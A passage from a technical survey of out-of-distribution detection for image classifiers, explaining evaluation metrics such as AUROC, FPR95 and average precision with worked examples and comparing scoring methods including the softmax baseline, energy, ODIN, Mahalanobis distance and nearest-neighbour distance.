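# Benchmarking out-of-distribution detection in image classifiers: metrics, random initialisations, training cost and the Deep Deterministic Uncertainty comparison

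## The detection task and the metrics that grade it

An image classifier assigns every image to one class from a fixed list. A network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles will therefore put a photograph of a house number into one of those ten classes, often with high confidence. Out-of-distribution detection is the attempt to identify such images before anyone acts on the classification. Researchers call images from the same source as the training images in-distribution (ID) and images from another source out-of-distribution (OOD). In most benchmarks, the OOD images show none of the classifier's classes.

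Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) give the usual medical example in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*. They describe a network trained to recognise certain skin lesions. In a clinic, doctors will also give it pictures of other skin conditions and pictures with no lesion. A system that flags those pictures can pass them to a person.

### The task

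A benchmark starts with a classifier trained on one dataset. The test set mixes fresh images from that dataset, which are the ID images, with images from a second dataset, which are the OOD images. The method under test computes one number for each image, the detection score, and this number ranks the images from familiar to unfamiliar. In everything below, a higher score means less familiar. A threshold $\lambda$ then turns the score into a decision:

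$$G(x) = \begin{cases} \text{OOD}, & S(x) \ge \lambda \\ \text{ID}, & S(x) < \lambda \end{cases}$$

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses this form for its shared benchmark, which has a public leaderboard. Some papers reverse the score, including *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which gives ID images the high scores. The direction makes no substantive difference, but overlooking it makes a formula easy to misread.

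The classifier's last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The largest probability is the classifier's confidence, and one minus the confidence can be used directly as an out-of-distribution score. Other methods work in feature space, the space of vectors that the network computes just before its final layer. They score an image by how far its vector lies from those of the training images, or by how few training vectors lie near it.

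Cottier (2020), in *Benchmarking deep networks for out-of-distribution detection*, a master's thesis at Edinburgh, gives a formula for the ideal that all these scores approximate. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the probability density of image $x$ under the source of the training images, and $p_{\text{w}}(x)$ its density under a much wider world of possible images, with the training images among them. The reference score is

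$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{w}}(x) - \log p_{\text{in}}(x),$$

and an image counts as OOD when $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold. Nobody knows either density for natural photographs, so practical scores are stand-ins. Cottier leaves the threshold open because the right value depends on the data and on the risks of the application.

The test labels record only where an image came from, so flagging an ID photograph counts as an error even if the classifier would have got it wrong and a user might have found the warning useful.

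### Datasets and training runs

Five datasets come up again and again. The sizes here are from Cottier and, for ImageNet, from Zhang and colleagues.

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, small colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, in 100 classes, none of which is a CIFAR-10 class.
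- SVHN consists of close-up photographs of house numbers, 73,257 for training and 26,032 for testing, with the ten digits as classes.
- Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, 100,000 training images and a size of 64 by 64 pixels.
- ImageNet, in its usual version ImageNet-1K, has 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes.

Near-OOD images resemble the training images, and far-OOD images clearly don't. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues put CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in the near group because those images also show particular objects. House numbers, handwritten digits, textures and scenery go in the far group. CIFAR-100 is especially close to CIFAR-10 because both datasets come from the same larger collection of small photographs.

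The distinction between near-OOD and far-OOD is less clear for ImageNet, whose thousand classes cover so much that it is hard to judge how similar another dataset's content is. Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD datasets for ImageNet by how badly existing detectors did on them. They placed iNaturalist and OpenImage-O in the far group, but Li and colleagues give both as near-OOD examples in their survey. A "near-OOD" result on ImageNet is therefore hard to interpret without the names of the datasets.

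An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and the number of epochs largely determines how much computation training a network takes. A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, including the initial weights. Training the same way with another seed gives a different network with somewhat different detection results. *GROOD* (2023), which presents a detection method, reports results from three training runs with different seeds, except on ImageNet-1K, where it uses networks that others had already trained.

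### AUROC

Suppose a detector flags every image whose score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Two rates describe how it does:

$$\text{TPR}(\tau) = \Pr(S > \tau \mid \text{OOD}), \qquad \text{FPR}(\tau) = \Pr(S > \tau \mid \text{ID}).$$

The true positive rate is the share of OOD images that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of ID images that it flags by mistake. A lower threshold raises both. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under that curve is the AUROC.

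The same area is also a probability, which is the easier way to think about it. Draw one OOD image and one ID image at random and call their scores $S^+$ and $S^-$. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-).$$

The half credit for ties follows *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey of detection in network data whose definitions apply unchanged to images. A value of 1 means every OOD image outranks every ID image, and random scores would give 0.5.

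A small example will serve for most of this section. Take five ID images and five OOD images with these scores:

- ID: 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.75
- OOD: 0.25, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90

Pairing each ID image with each OOD image gives 25 pairs. The OOD image at 0.25 outranks three ID images, those at 0.50 and 0.70 outrank four each, and those at 0.80 and 0.90 outrank all five. The OOD image ranks higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84.

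The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score or taking its logarithm leaves it at 0.84, so a benchmark can compare a probability with a log-density without putting them on a common scale. Calling the ID images "positive" and reversing the direction of the score doesn't change the AUROC either, since the pairs are the same. It would also stay at 0.84 if the test set had ten times as many ID images with the same spread of scores. FPR95 and average precision, the other two common metrics, also depend only on the order of the scores, but both change with the choice of positive class.

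### FPR95 and its two meanings

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Unlike the AUROC, it describes a single operating point, which is closer to how a detector would be used. However, FPR95 is ambiguous unless the positive class is specified, because either the in-distribution or the out-of-distribution images could be treated as positive.

If OOD is the positive class, one lowers the threshold until the detector catches 95% of the OOD images and then counts the ID images it has flagged along the way. If ID is the positive class, one sets the threshold so that 95% of the ID images pass and then counts the OOD images that pass with them:

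$$\text{FPR95}_{\text{OOD positive}} = \Pr(S > \tau_{\text{OOD}} \mid \text{ID}), \quad \text{with } \Pr(S > \tau_{\text{OOD}} \mid \text{OOD}) = 0.95$$

$$\text{FPR95}_{\text{ID positive}} = \Pr(S \le \tau_{\text{ID}} \mid \text{OOD}), \quad \text{with } \Pr(S \le \tau_{\text{ID}} \mid \text{ID}) = 0.95$$

With only five images per group, reaching 95% means including all five. To catch every OOD image in the example, the detector must flag everything scoring 0.25 or higher, including the ID images at 0.30 and 0.75, so the FPR95 is 40%. To accept every ID image, it must accept everything scoring 0.75 or lower, including the OOD images at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.70, so the FPR95 is 60%.

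Suppose a second detector, B, gives the ID images the same scores as before but gives the five OOD images 0.07, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. It ranks four of the OOD images above every ID image and the fifth near the bottom. B also scores the OOD image higher in 21 of the 25 ID-OOD pairs.

| Metric | First detector | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| FPR95, OOD positive (lower is better) | 40% | 80% |
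| FPR95, ID positive (lower is better) | 60% | 20% |
| Average precision, OOD positive | 0.853 | 0.911 |
| Average precision, ID positive | 0.885 | 0.810 |

The two detectors have the same AUROC, but which one has the better FPR95 depends entirely on the convention. The same is true of average precision, defined below. A test set of ten images is unrealistically small, but the mechanism is general. A handful of OOD images that look very familiar will greatly worsen the first version of FPR95 and barely change the second.

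Both versions are in current use. ID is the positive class in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the detector ODIN, in the survey by Li and colleagues, and in the ImageNet benchmark *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (September 2026). *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) also treats ID as positive. It reports that a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images also accepts 66.5% of OOD images, on average over 14 ImageNet models and three OOD datasets.

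Other papers treat OOD as the positive class. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a reinforcement learning benchmark, sets the threshold where the detector catches 95% of the anomalies. For images, Zhang and colleagues also treat OOD as positive, although the first edition of their benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), treated ID as positive. They say they follow a 2016 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel, which started this line of work, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues cite the same paper as an example of treating ID as positive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues add that some papers never state which class is positive.

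Some papers mix the two conventions within a single definition. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, treats OOD as the positive class but defines FPR95 as the false positive rate when the detector classifies 95% of the ID data correctly. Taken literally, that rate is 5% for every detector, because the false positives are the ID images it gets wrong. One of the two statements must be wrong, but a reader can't tell which from the wording. Metrics with different names can also be equivalent. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) treats OOD as positive and reports the share of OOD images that a detector catches when it flags 5% of the ID images, which equals 100% minus the ID-positive FPR95.

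On balance, the ID-positive version seems better suited to practical use. Its threshold needs only ID images, which the owner of a classifier always has, and it stays the same across OOD datasets. The OOD-positive version reasonably measures how many false alarms result from catching nearly every OOD image, but its threshold is set using the OOD test images themselves, so it changes with each OOD dataset. Someone deploying a detector doesn't have those images.

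The estimate also has sampling error, which depends on the size of the OOD dataset. With ID as the positive class and a fixed threshold, each of $n$ OOD images either passes or doesn't, so the measured rate has variance $p(1-p)/n$, where $p$ is the true rate. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* has 655 OOD images, so the standard deviation is at most 1.95 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval extends at most 3.9 points either way. To check this, the paper cut the larger datasets it compared down to random subsets of 655 images, a thousand times each. The results had a standard deviation of 1.39 to 1.80 points, compared with a spread of 12.7 to 16.4 points between datasets. A few hundred images are therefore enough to tell an easy dataset from a hard one, but not to separate two detectors whose rates differ by one point.

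### Average precision and the base rate

Precision is the share of flagged images that really are OOD. Recall is another name for the true positive rate. Average precision goes down the list of images from the highest score to the lowest and averages the precision over the steps at which recall rises:

$$\text{AP} = \sum_{j} (R_j - R_{j-1})\,P_j,$$

where $P_j$ and $R_j$ are the precision and recall after including every image down to the $j$-th distinct score. Many papers call it AUPR, for the area under the precision-recall curve. In the example, the first detector meets its OOD images at precisions of 1, 1, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/7, and the average is 0.853. With ID as positive, working up from the lowest score, it is 0.885. Because the two differ, some papers report both, usually as AUPR-Out and AUPR-In.

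Average precision depends on the share of OOD images in the test set. If each ID image in the example appeared ten times, OOD images would make up 9% of the total instead of half. The AUROC would stay at 0.84 and the OOD-positive FPR95 at 40%, but the average precision with OOD as positive would fall from 0.85 to 0.54. Random scores give an average precision roughly equal to the OOD share, so the baseline is about 0.5 for Mittag and colleagues, who balance their test data.

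Most image benchmarks have no such balance, and their share of OOD images simply depends on the sizes of the datasets. The full CIFAR-10 and SVHN test sets together are 72% OOD. The ImageNet benchmark of Zhang and colleagues compares 45,000 ID images with 49,000 images from one near-OOD dataset, SSB-hard, and 5,879 from the other, NINCO. Random scores would give an average precision of about 0.52 on the first and 0.12 on the second. Averaging such figures across datasets makes little sense, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* instead reports average precision separately for each OOD share.

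The dependence is a nuisance for comparing papers, but it reflects something real that the AUROC leaves out. Let $\pi$ be the share of OOD images among those a system receives. Then

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

A detector that catches 95% of OOD images and wrongly flags 20% of ID images has a precision of 0.475/0.575, or about 83%, when half the images are OOD. If only 1% are OOD, a set of 10,000 images contains 100 OOD images, of which the detector catches 95, and 9,900 ID images, of which it flags 1,980. Fewer than 5% of the 2,075 flagged images are then OOD, so a reviewer would see about twenty false alarms for each OOD image. To reach even 50% precision at this base rate, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1% of ID images.

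The detector's ROC curve is identical in both situations. *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that the AUROC can mislead if the two classes have different base rates, because it stays the same even when the detector becomes far less useful.

### Expected calibration error

The metrics so far use only the order of the scores. Expected calibration error (ECE) concerns the values themselves, specifically the classifier's confidence. A classifier is calibrated if it is right 80% of the time on images where its confidence is 80%, and so on for every level. To measure the gap, one sorts the $n$ test images into $M$ bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there:

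$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a classifier's predictions fall into two bins of 100 images each. In the first, its average confidence is 0.90 and it gets 80 images right. In the second, its average confidence is 0.60 and it gets 55 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, and the ECE is their average, 0.075, because the bins are the same size. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 bins, following earlier work.

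Papers on OOD detection often report ECE next to the AUROC, but neither is evidence about the other. The usual ECE is computed from ID images alone, since an image outside all the classes has no correct answer to compare with. A classifier can also be calibrated and still useless for ranking. One that is right 80% of the time and assigns 80% confidence to every image has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't be used to distinguish any image from another.

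Hebbalaguppe and colleagues report the reverse case. They measure how well confidence separates a network's correct predictions from its wrong ones, again as an area under the ROC curve. On CIFAR-100, a plainly trained network has an area of 98.34% and an ECE of 5.95%. With a training method called LogitNorm, the area is barely lower, at 97.32%, but the ECE is 67.80%.

### Scoring the threshold

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues think that a detection metric should also reflect the score values, because someone has to pick a threshold. They simulated the scores of nine detectors in three groups, with AUROC matching to four decimal places within each group. In the group with perfect AUROC, one detector leaves a wide gap between ID and OOD scores and another leaves hardly any, but the two get equal results on the standard metrics. With the second detector, a slightly misplaced threshold would make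 detection much worse, and such an error is to be expected on new images.

Their proposal is the Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC). For scores between 0 and 1, it plots the false positive rate and the false negative rate (the share of OOD images missed) against the threshold and averages the two areas:

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{\text{AUFPR} + \text{AUFNR}}{2}.$$

A lower AUTC is better. A detector that gives every ID image a score of 0 and every OOD image a score of 1 has an AUTC of 0, and an uninformative detector has an AUTC of 0.5.

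The formula reduces to something simple. The area under the false positive curve equals the average ID score, and the area under the false negative curve equals one minus the average OOD score. So

$$\text{AUTC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + \bar{S}_{\text{ID}} - \bar{S}_{\text{OOD}}\bigr),$$

and the metric measures the distance between two averages. In the running example these are 0.28 and 0.63, for an AUTC of 0.325. Halve all ten scores and it rises to 0.4125, although a halved threshold would sort every image exactly as before. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity to rescaling. It's a serious limitation for a benchmark, because many detection scores have no natural range from 0 to 1, and whoever squeezes them into it partly decides the result.

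The metric was also tested on two real detectors for CIFAR-10, ODIN and SNGP. ODIN adjusts the softmax outputs of a trained network and slightly perturbs its inputs. SNGP changes the network so that its feature space preserves distances between images. LSUN, one of the OOD datasets, consists of scenes such as classrooms and bridges. All figures are percentages.

| OOD dataset | Detector | AUROC | AUTC | OOD images missed at 5% false alarms |
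|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | ODIN | 99.11 | 33.57 | 4.30 |
| Tiny ImageNet | SNGP | 97.38 | 26.42 | 14.11 |
| LSUN | ODIN | 97.89 | 35.21 | 11.40 |
| LSUN | SNGP | 99.09 | 16.13 | 5.02 |
| SVHN | ODIN | 89.90 | 40.41 | 50.92 |
| SVHN | SNGP | 99.06 | 18.32 | 4.95 |

The last column is the ID-positive FPR95 under another name. On LSUN and SVHN, SNGP does better than ODIN on all three metrics. On Tiny ImageNet, ODIN has the better AUROC and SNGP has the better AUTC, but SNGP misses more than three times as many OOD images as ODIN at the same false alarm rate. So on the only dataset where AUROC and AUTC rank the detectors differently, the error rate at a fixed threshold gives the same ranking as AUROC.

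The AUTC may still be useful as a measure of how sensitive a detector is to its choice of threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues moved each detector to a second threshold, chosen with CIFAR-100 as a validation set, and found that each detector's misses changed most on the dataset where its AUTC was highest. The pattern doesn't hold between detectors. On Tiny ImageNet, ODIN's misses fell by about 4 points and SNGP's by about 11, though SNGP has the lower, and so better, AUTC. Two detectors and three datasets are weak evidence either way, and the experiment was meant only as a demonstration.

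Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also recommend that benchmarks choose a single threshold from ID images, or from a separate set of OOD images, and report both error rates at that threshold across all the OOD datasets. Benchmarks usually treat each pairing of an ID and an OOD dataset as its own problem, so a fixed-threshold metric may use a different threshold for every OOD dataset, whereas a deployed detector has one threshold for all inputs. This recommendation looks stronger to a sceptic of the new metric because it doesn't depend on adopting one. It would also settle the ambiguity of FPR95.

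### The case for keeping AUROC

Some studies use the AUTC, including *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), which is about arc welding. But the AUROC remains the standard metric on the OpenOOD leaderboard, as *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) notes, and there are decent reasons for that besides habit.

How harmful a missed OOD image or a false alarm is, and how common OOD images are, depends on the application. The designer of a benchmark doesn't know these things, so fixing a threshold means guessing them. The AUROC is also unaffected by the inconsistencies described above. A reader can compare AUROCs from two papers on the same datasets without knowing which class was treated as positive, how many images of each kind were used or how the scores were scaled. FPR95, average precision and the AUTC each depend on at least one of these choices.

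Some evidence suggests that conclusions drawn from the AUROC also hold for FPR95. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) examined whether more accurate classifiers are also better at OOD detection, and repeated the whole analysis with FPR95 to check that the result didn't depend on using the AUROC. The trend was the same, with the curve mirrored because a lower FPR95 is better, and the overall correlation with accuracy was close to zero (a Spearman coefficient of −0.04). This supports using the AUROC to identify broad trends across many models. It is much weaker evidence for comparisons between two detectors whose AUROCs differ by only a point or two, since even detectors with equal AUROCs can have very different error rates at the threshold someone would use, as with detector B above.

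## The 2016 softmax baseline and the scores compared with it

Most papers on OOD detection compare their method with the classifier's confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this score as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They observed that classifiers are often very confident about images unlike those in their training set, but on average are even more confident about familiar ones. Confidence can therefore be badly wrong as a probability and still be good at ranking familiar images above unfamiliar ones.

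Let $z_1, \dots, z_K$ be the logits for the $K$ classes and $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$ the softmax probabilities. With higher scores meaning less familiar, the maximum softmax score is

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k p_k(x).$$

Many papers use the opposite sign, here and in most of the formulas below.

### The 2016 experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For OOD images they reused datasets collected for other purposes. They tested the CIFAR classifiers on photographs of scenes from the SUN dataset and on random noise. They tested the MNIST classifier on handwritten characters (Omniglot), printed characters (notMNIST), black-and-white CIFAR-10 images and two kinds of noise. All figures are percentages.

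| Training set | OOD images | AUROC | Average precision, OOD positive (chance level) | Mean confidence on OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN | 95 | 97 (67) | 72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97 | 95 (51) | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN | 91 | 96 (73) | 56 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88 | 80 (57) | 77 |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 96 | 96 (48) | 86 |
| MNIST | notMNIST | 85 | 88 (50) | 92 |
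| MNIST | Black-and-white CIFAR-10 | 95 | 95 (50) | 87 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90 | 91 (50) | 91 |
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 99 | 98 (50) | 83 |

The digit classifier's confidence averaged 91% on Gaussian noise, but ranking images by confidence still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%. Confidence also separated the classifiers' correct predictions from their mistakes, with an AUROC of 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100.

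Hendrycks and Gimpel ran similar tests on text and speech, and detection was weakest on material close to the training data. A classifier of newsgroup posts reached an AUROC of only 75% on topics left out of its training, and a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text reached 61% on weblogs. These results already showed in 2016 that near-OOD detection was difficult, but the CIFAR tests did not, as they used only scenes and noise.

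The 2016 baseline paper reports AUROC and average precision but not FPR95. It calls ID images positive when describing its image tests, but it computes average precision twice, once with ID images as the positive class and once with OOD images. This may be why later papers cite it for opposite conventions.

It is also unclear whether the paper used all the ID test images or only the correctly classified ones, because its descriptions differ. The chance levels fit better with only the correctly classified images. The two CIFAR test sets are the same size, but in the tests against Gaussian noise, ID images make up 49% of the total for CIFAR-10 and 43% for CIFAR-100, whose classifier gets about a fifth of its images wrong. Misclassified images tend to have low confidence, so leaving them out makes detection easier. Current benchmarks include them, so their figures aren't directly comparable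 with the paper's.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with building tests from existing datasets. Later image benchmarks kept that practice, along with the AUROC and the softmax score as a baseline. They have mostly dropped noise images and often report FPR95 instead of average precision. Hendrycks and Gimpel advised researchers to test on more than images, and to compute the softmax score on their own classifiers rather than compare with the paper's numbers.

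### Entropy, maximum logit and energy

Softmax entropy uses all the probabilities instead of only the largest:

$$S_{\text{ent}}(x) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

The entropy of the softmax output is highest when the probabilities are equal and zero when one class has all the probability. The outputs (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same maximum, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95. In practice, entropy and the maximum softmax probability mostly agree as scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried the divergence of the softmax output from a uniform distribution, which equals $\log K$ minus the entropy for $K$ classes, and found its results highly correlated with those of the maximum softmax score.

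Both scores have the same blind spot. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so any score computed from those probabilities ignores the overall level of the logits. Consider two images whose logits differ by exactly 10 in every class:

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | (4, 1, 0) | (14, 11, 10) |
| Largest softmax probability | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.27 | 0.27 |
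| Largest logit | 4 | 14 |
| Log of the summed exponentials | 4.07 | 14.07 |

The maximum-logit score, $S_{\text{ML}}(x) = -\max_k z_k$, omits the softmax, so it differs between the two images. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) introduced the score for larger images and hundreds of classes, and reported that it beat earlier methods on all the paper's large-scale tasks.

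The energy score uses the log of the summed exponentials. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy as

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T},$$

with the temperature $T$ usually set to 1. Because of the minus sign, the energies of images A and B are −4.07 and −14.07. Image A has the higher energy and so counts as less familiar. Papers that omit the minus sign would give 4.07 and 14.07 and reverse the direction.

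With $T = 1$, the link between the energy and the softmax score is

$$\log \max_k p_k = \max_k z_k + E(x).$$

The log of the softmax confidence is the sum of the top logit and the energy. A familiar image tends to have a large top logit and a low energy, so the two largely cancel. Liu and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 image and a house number from SVHN. The two images have softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

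Maximum logit and energy are nearly the same score. The log of the summed exponentials is at least as large as the largest logit and exceeds it by at most $\log K$, which is 2.3 for ten classes. Energy therefore adds little unless several classes have logits close to the top one.

On a CIFAR-10 classifier tested against six OOD datasets, replacing the softmax score with the energy score lowered the average ID-positive FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%, but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On SVHN, the FPR95 improved from 48.5% to 35.6%, while the AUROC worsened from 91.9% to 91.0%.

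Liu and colleagues also argue that energy is theoretically aligned with the probability density of the images, which seems too strong. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it doesn't directly fix the overall level of the logits. For example, the loss is the same for logits of (4, 1, 0) and (14, 11, 10). The link between this level and an image's familiarity is an empirical finding about trained networks, and it could fail for a network trained differently.

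### High confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU networks, a common type of network, are inherently prone to high confidence on distant inputs. A ReLU passes positive values through and sets negative ones to zero. The network's logits are therefore piecewise linear, meaning that the input space splits into finitely many regions and every logit is a linear function of the input within each region.

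Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$. Beyond some point, $\alpha x$ stays in one region for good, where

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha a_k + b_k.$$

The gap between the top logit and any other then grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Since the softmax exponentiates those gaps, the top probability approaches 1 unless two classes tie for the largest $a_k$. With slopes of 2, 1 and 0.5 and no constants, the top probability is 0.63 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.99 at $\alpha = 5$.

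Energy and maximum logit have the same problem. In that example, the log of the summed exponentials rises from 2.5 to 10.0, so the energy falls and the input looks more familiar as it moves further away.

Pixel values have limits, though, so no photograph is arbitrarily far from the training set, and the argument only partly explains why house numbers fool a CIFAR-10 classifier. A simpler reason is that the softmax compares the classes only with each other, and an image can resemble trucks more than any other class without looking much like a truck. Shared backgrounds may also contribute. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* that photographs of birds and butterflies often contain branches and flowers, which also appear in OOD pictures of natural scenes. A network that relies on the background may respond strongly to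 both. They fine-tune the network to respond less to background patches.

### ODIN

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* keeps the softmax score but changes how to compute it. ODIN first divides the logits by a temperature $T$:

$$p_k(x; T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

It then moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the largest probability, and scores the altered image:

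$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \log \max_k p_k(x; T)\bigr), \qquad S_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = -\max_k p_k(\tilde{x}; T).$$

The perturbation tends to raise confidence more on ID images than on OOD images, which widens the gap between them. The temperature can be as high as 1,000, where the largest probability is roughly $\frac{1}{K}\bigl(1 + (\max_k z_k - \bar{z})/T\bigr)$ and $\bar{z}$ is the average logit. The ranking then depends on how far the top logit is above the average. That difference is 2.33 for both image A and image B, so temperature alone can't separate them. The perturbation might, because its effect depends on how the logits respond to pixel changes.

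ODIN needs a forward pass, a backward pass to get the gradient, and a second forward pass on the altered image. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* held out 1,000 images from each OOD dataset to choose $T$ and $\varepsilon$, so the settings were fitted to the same kind of image that the detector was then tested on. On CIFAR-10 against crops of Tiny ImageNet, the ID-positive FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3% with a DenseNet, but only from 38.9% to 23.4% with a Wide ResNet.

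### Distances in feature space

Scores based on distance ignore the logits and ask where the image's feature vector $\phi(x)$ lies relative to those of the training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat the training features of each class as a Gaussian cloud. Each class $c$ has its own mean $\mu_c$, and all classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

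$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\,(\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c).$$

The inverse covariance scales each direction by how much the training features vary along it. Suppose the features have variance 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another. A vector two units from the class mean scores $2^2/4 = 1$ if it lies along the first direction and $2^2/0.25 = 16$ if it lies along the second.

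This requires one pass over the training images to estimate the means and the covariance, but no retraining. Lee and colleagues refined the method by perturbing the pixels, as ODIN does, and by taking a weighted sum of the scores from several layers, with weights learned from validation images. The table gives their results, in percentages, for a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN as the out-of-distribution data.

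| Score | OOD images caught at 5% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 32.5 | 89.9 |
| ODIN | 86.6 | 96.7 |
| Mahalanobis, final features only | 54.5 | 93.9 |
| Mahalanobis with perturbation | 92.3 | 98.3 |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 91.5 | 98.4 |
| Mahalanobis with both | 96.4 | 99.1 |

The plain Mahalanobis distance performs much worse than ODIN, but adding either refinement makes it perform better than ODIN. "Mahalanobis" in a results table can therefore refer to detectors that perform very differently. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty belongs to the same family, but uses the density of the training features instead of the distance to the nearest class.

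Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dispense with the Gaussian assumption, having found in a statistical test that real feature vectors violate it. They scale each feature vector to length one (L2 normalisation) and take the distance to the $k$-th nearest training vector:

$$\hat\phi(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert_2}, \qquad S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = \lVert\hat\phi(x) - \hat\phi_{(k)}\rVert_2.$$

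The scaling discards the vector's length, which some other detectors use as a score. The detector has to store the training vectors and search them for every test image. Sun and colleagues used validation data to choose $k$ from ten values, selecting $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 200$ for CIFAR-100.

They compared the scores on one CIFAR-10 network with five OOD datasets. Nearest-neighbour distance had the best average AUROC of the five scores described so far that they tested, at 94.6%, against 93.1% for energy, 93.0% for ODIN, 90.9% for maximum softmax and 86.5% for Mahalanobis. The Mahalanobis results varied widely between datasets. The score's ID-positive FPR95 was 9% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and 84% on Places365, a dataset of scenes, so testing it only on SVHN would have made it look excellent.

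Changing how the network was trained improved results more than switching from the energy score to nearest-neighbour distance had. With supervised contrastive learning, which pulls the features of each class together, the average AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance rose to 97.9%. However, that network also trained for 500 epochs instead of 100, so some of the gain may come from the longer training.

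### Disagreement within a deep ensemble

A deep ensemble consists of $M$ networks trained independently from different seeds. Averaging their softmax outputs $p^{(m)}$ gives $\bar{p}$, and two scores follow from it:

$$S_{\text{PE}}(x) = H(\bar{p}), \qquad S_{\text{MI}}(x) = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\bigl(p^{(m)}\bigr),$$

where $H$ is the entropy. The first is the predictive entropy. The second is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of network, and it measures how much the networks disagree.

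Suppose two networks both output (0.5, 0.5). The predictive entropy is 0.69 and the mutual information is zero. If one outputs (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the average is still (0.5, 0.5), so the predictive entropy is still 0.69, but the mutual information is 0.37.

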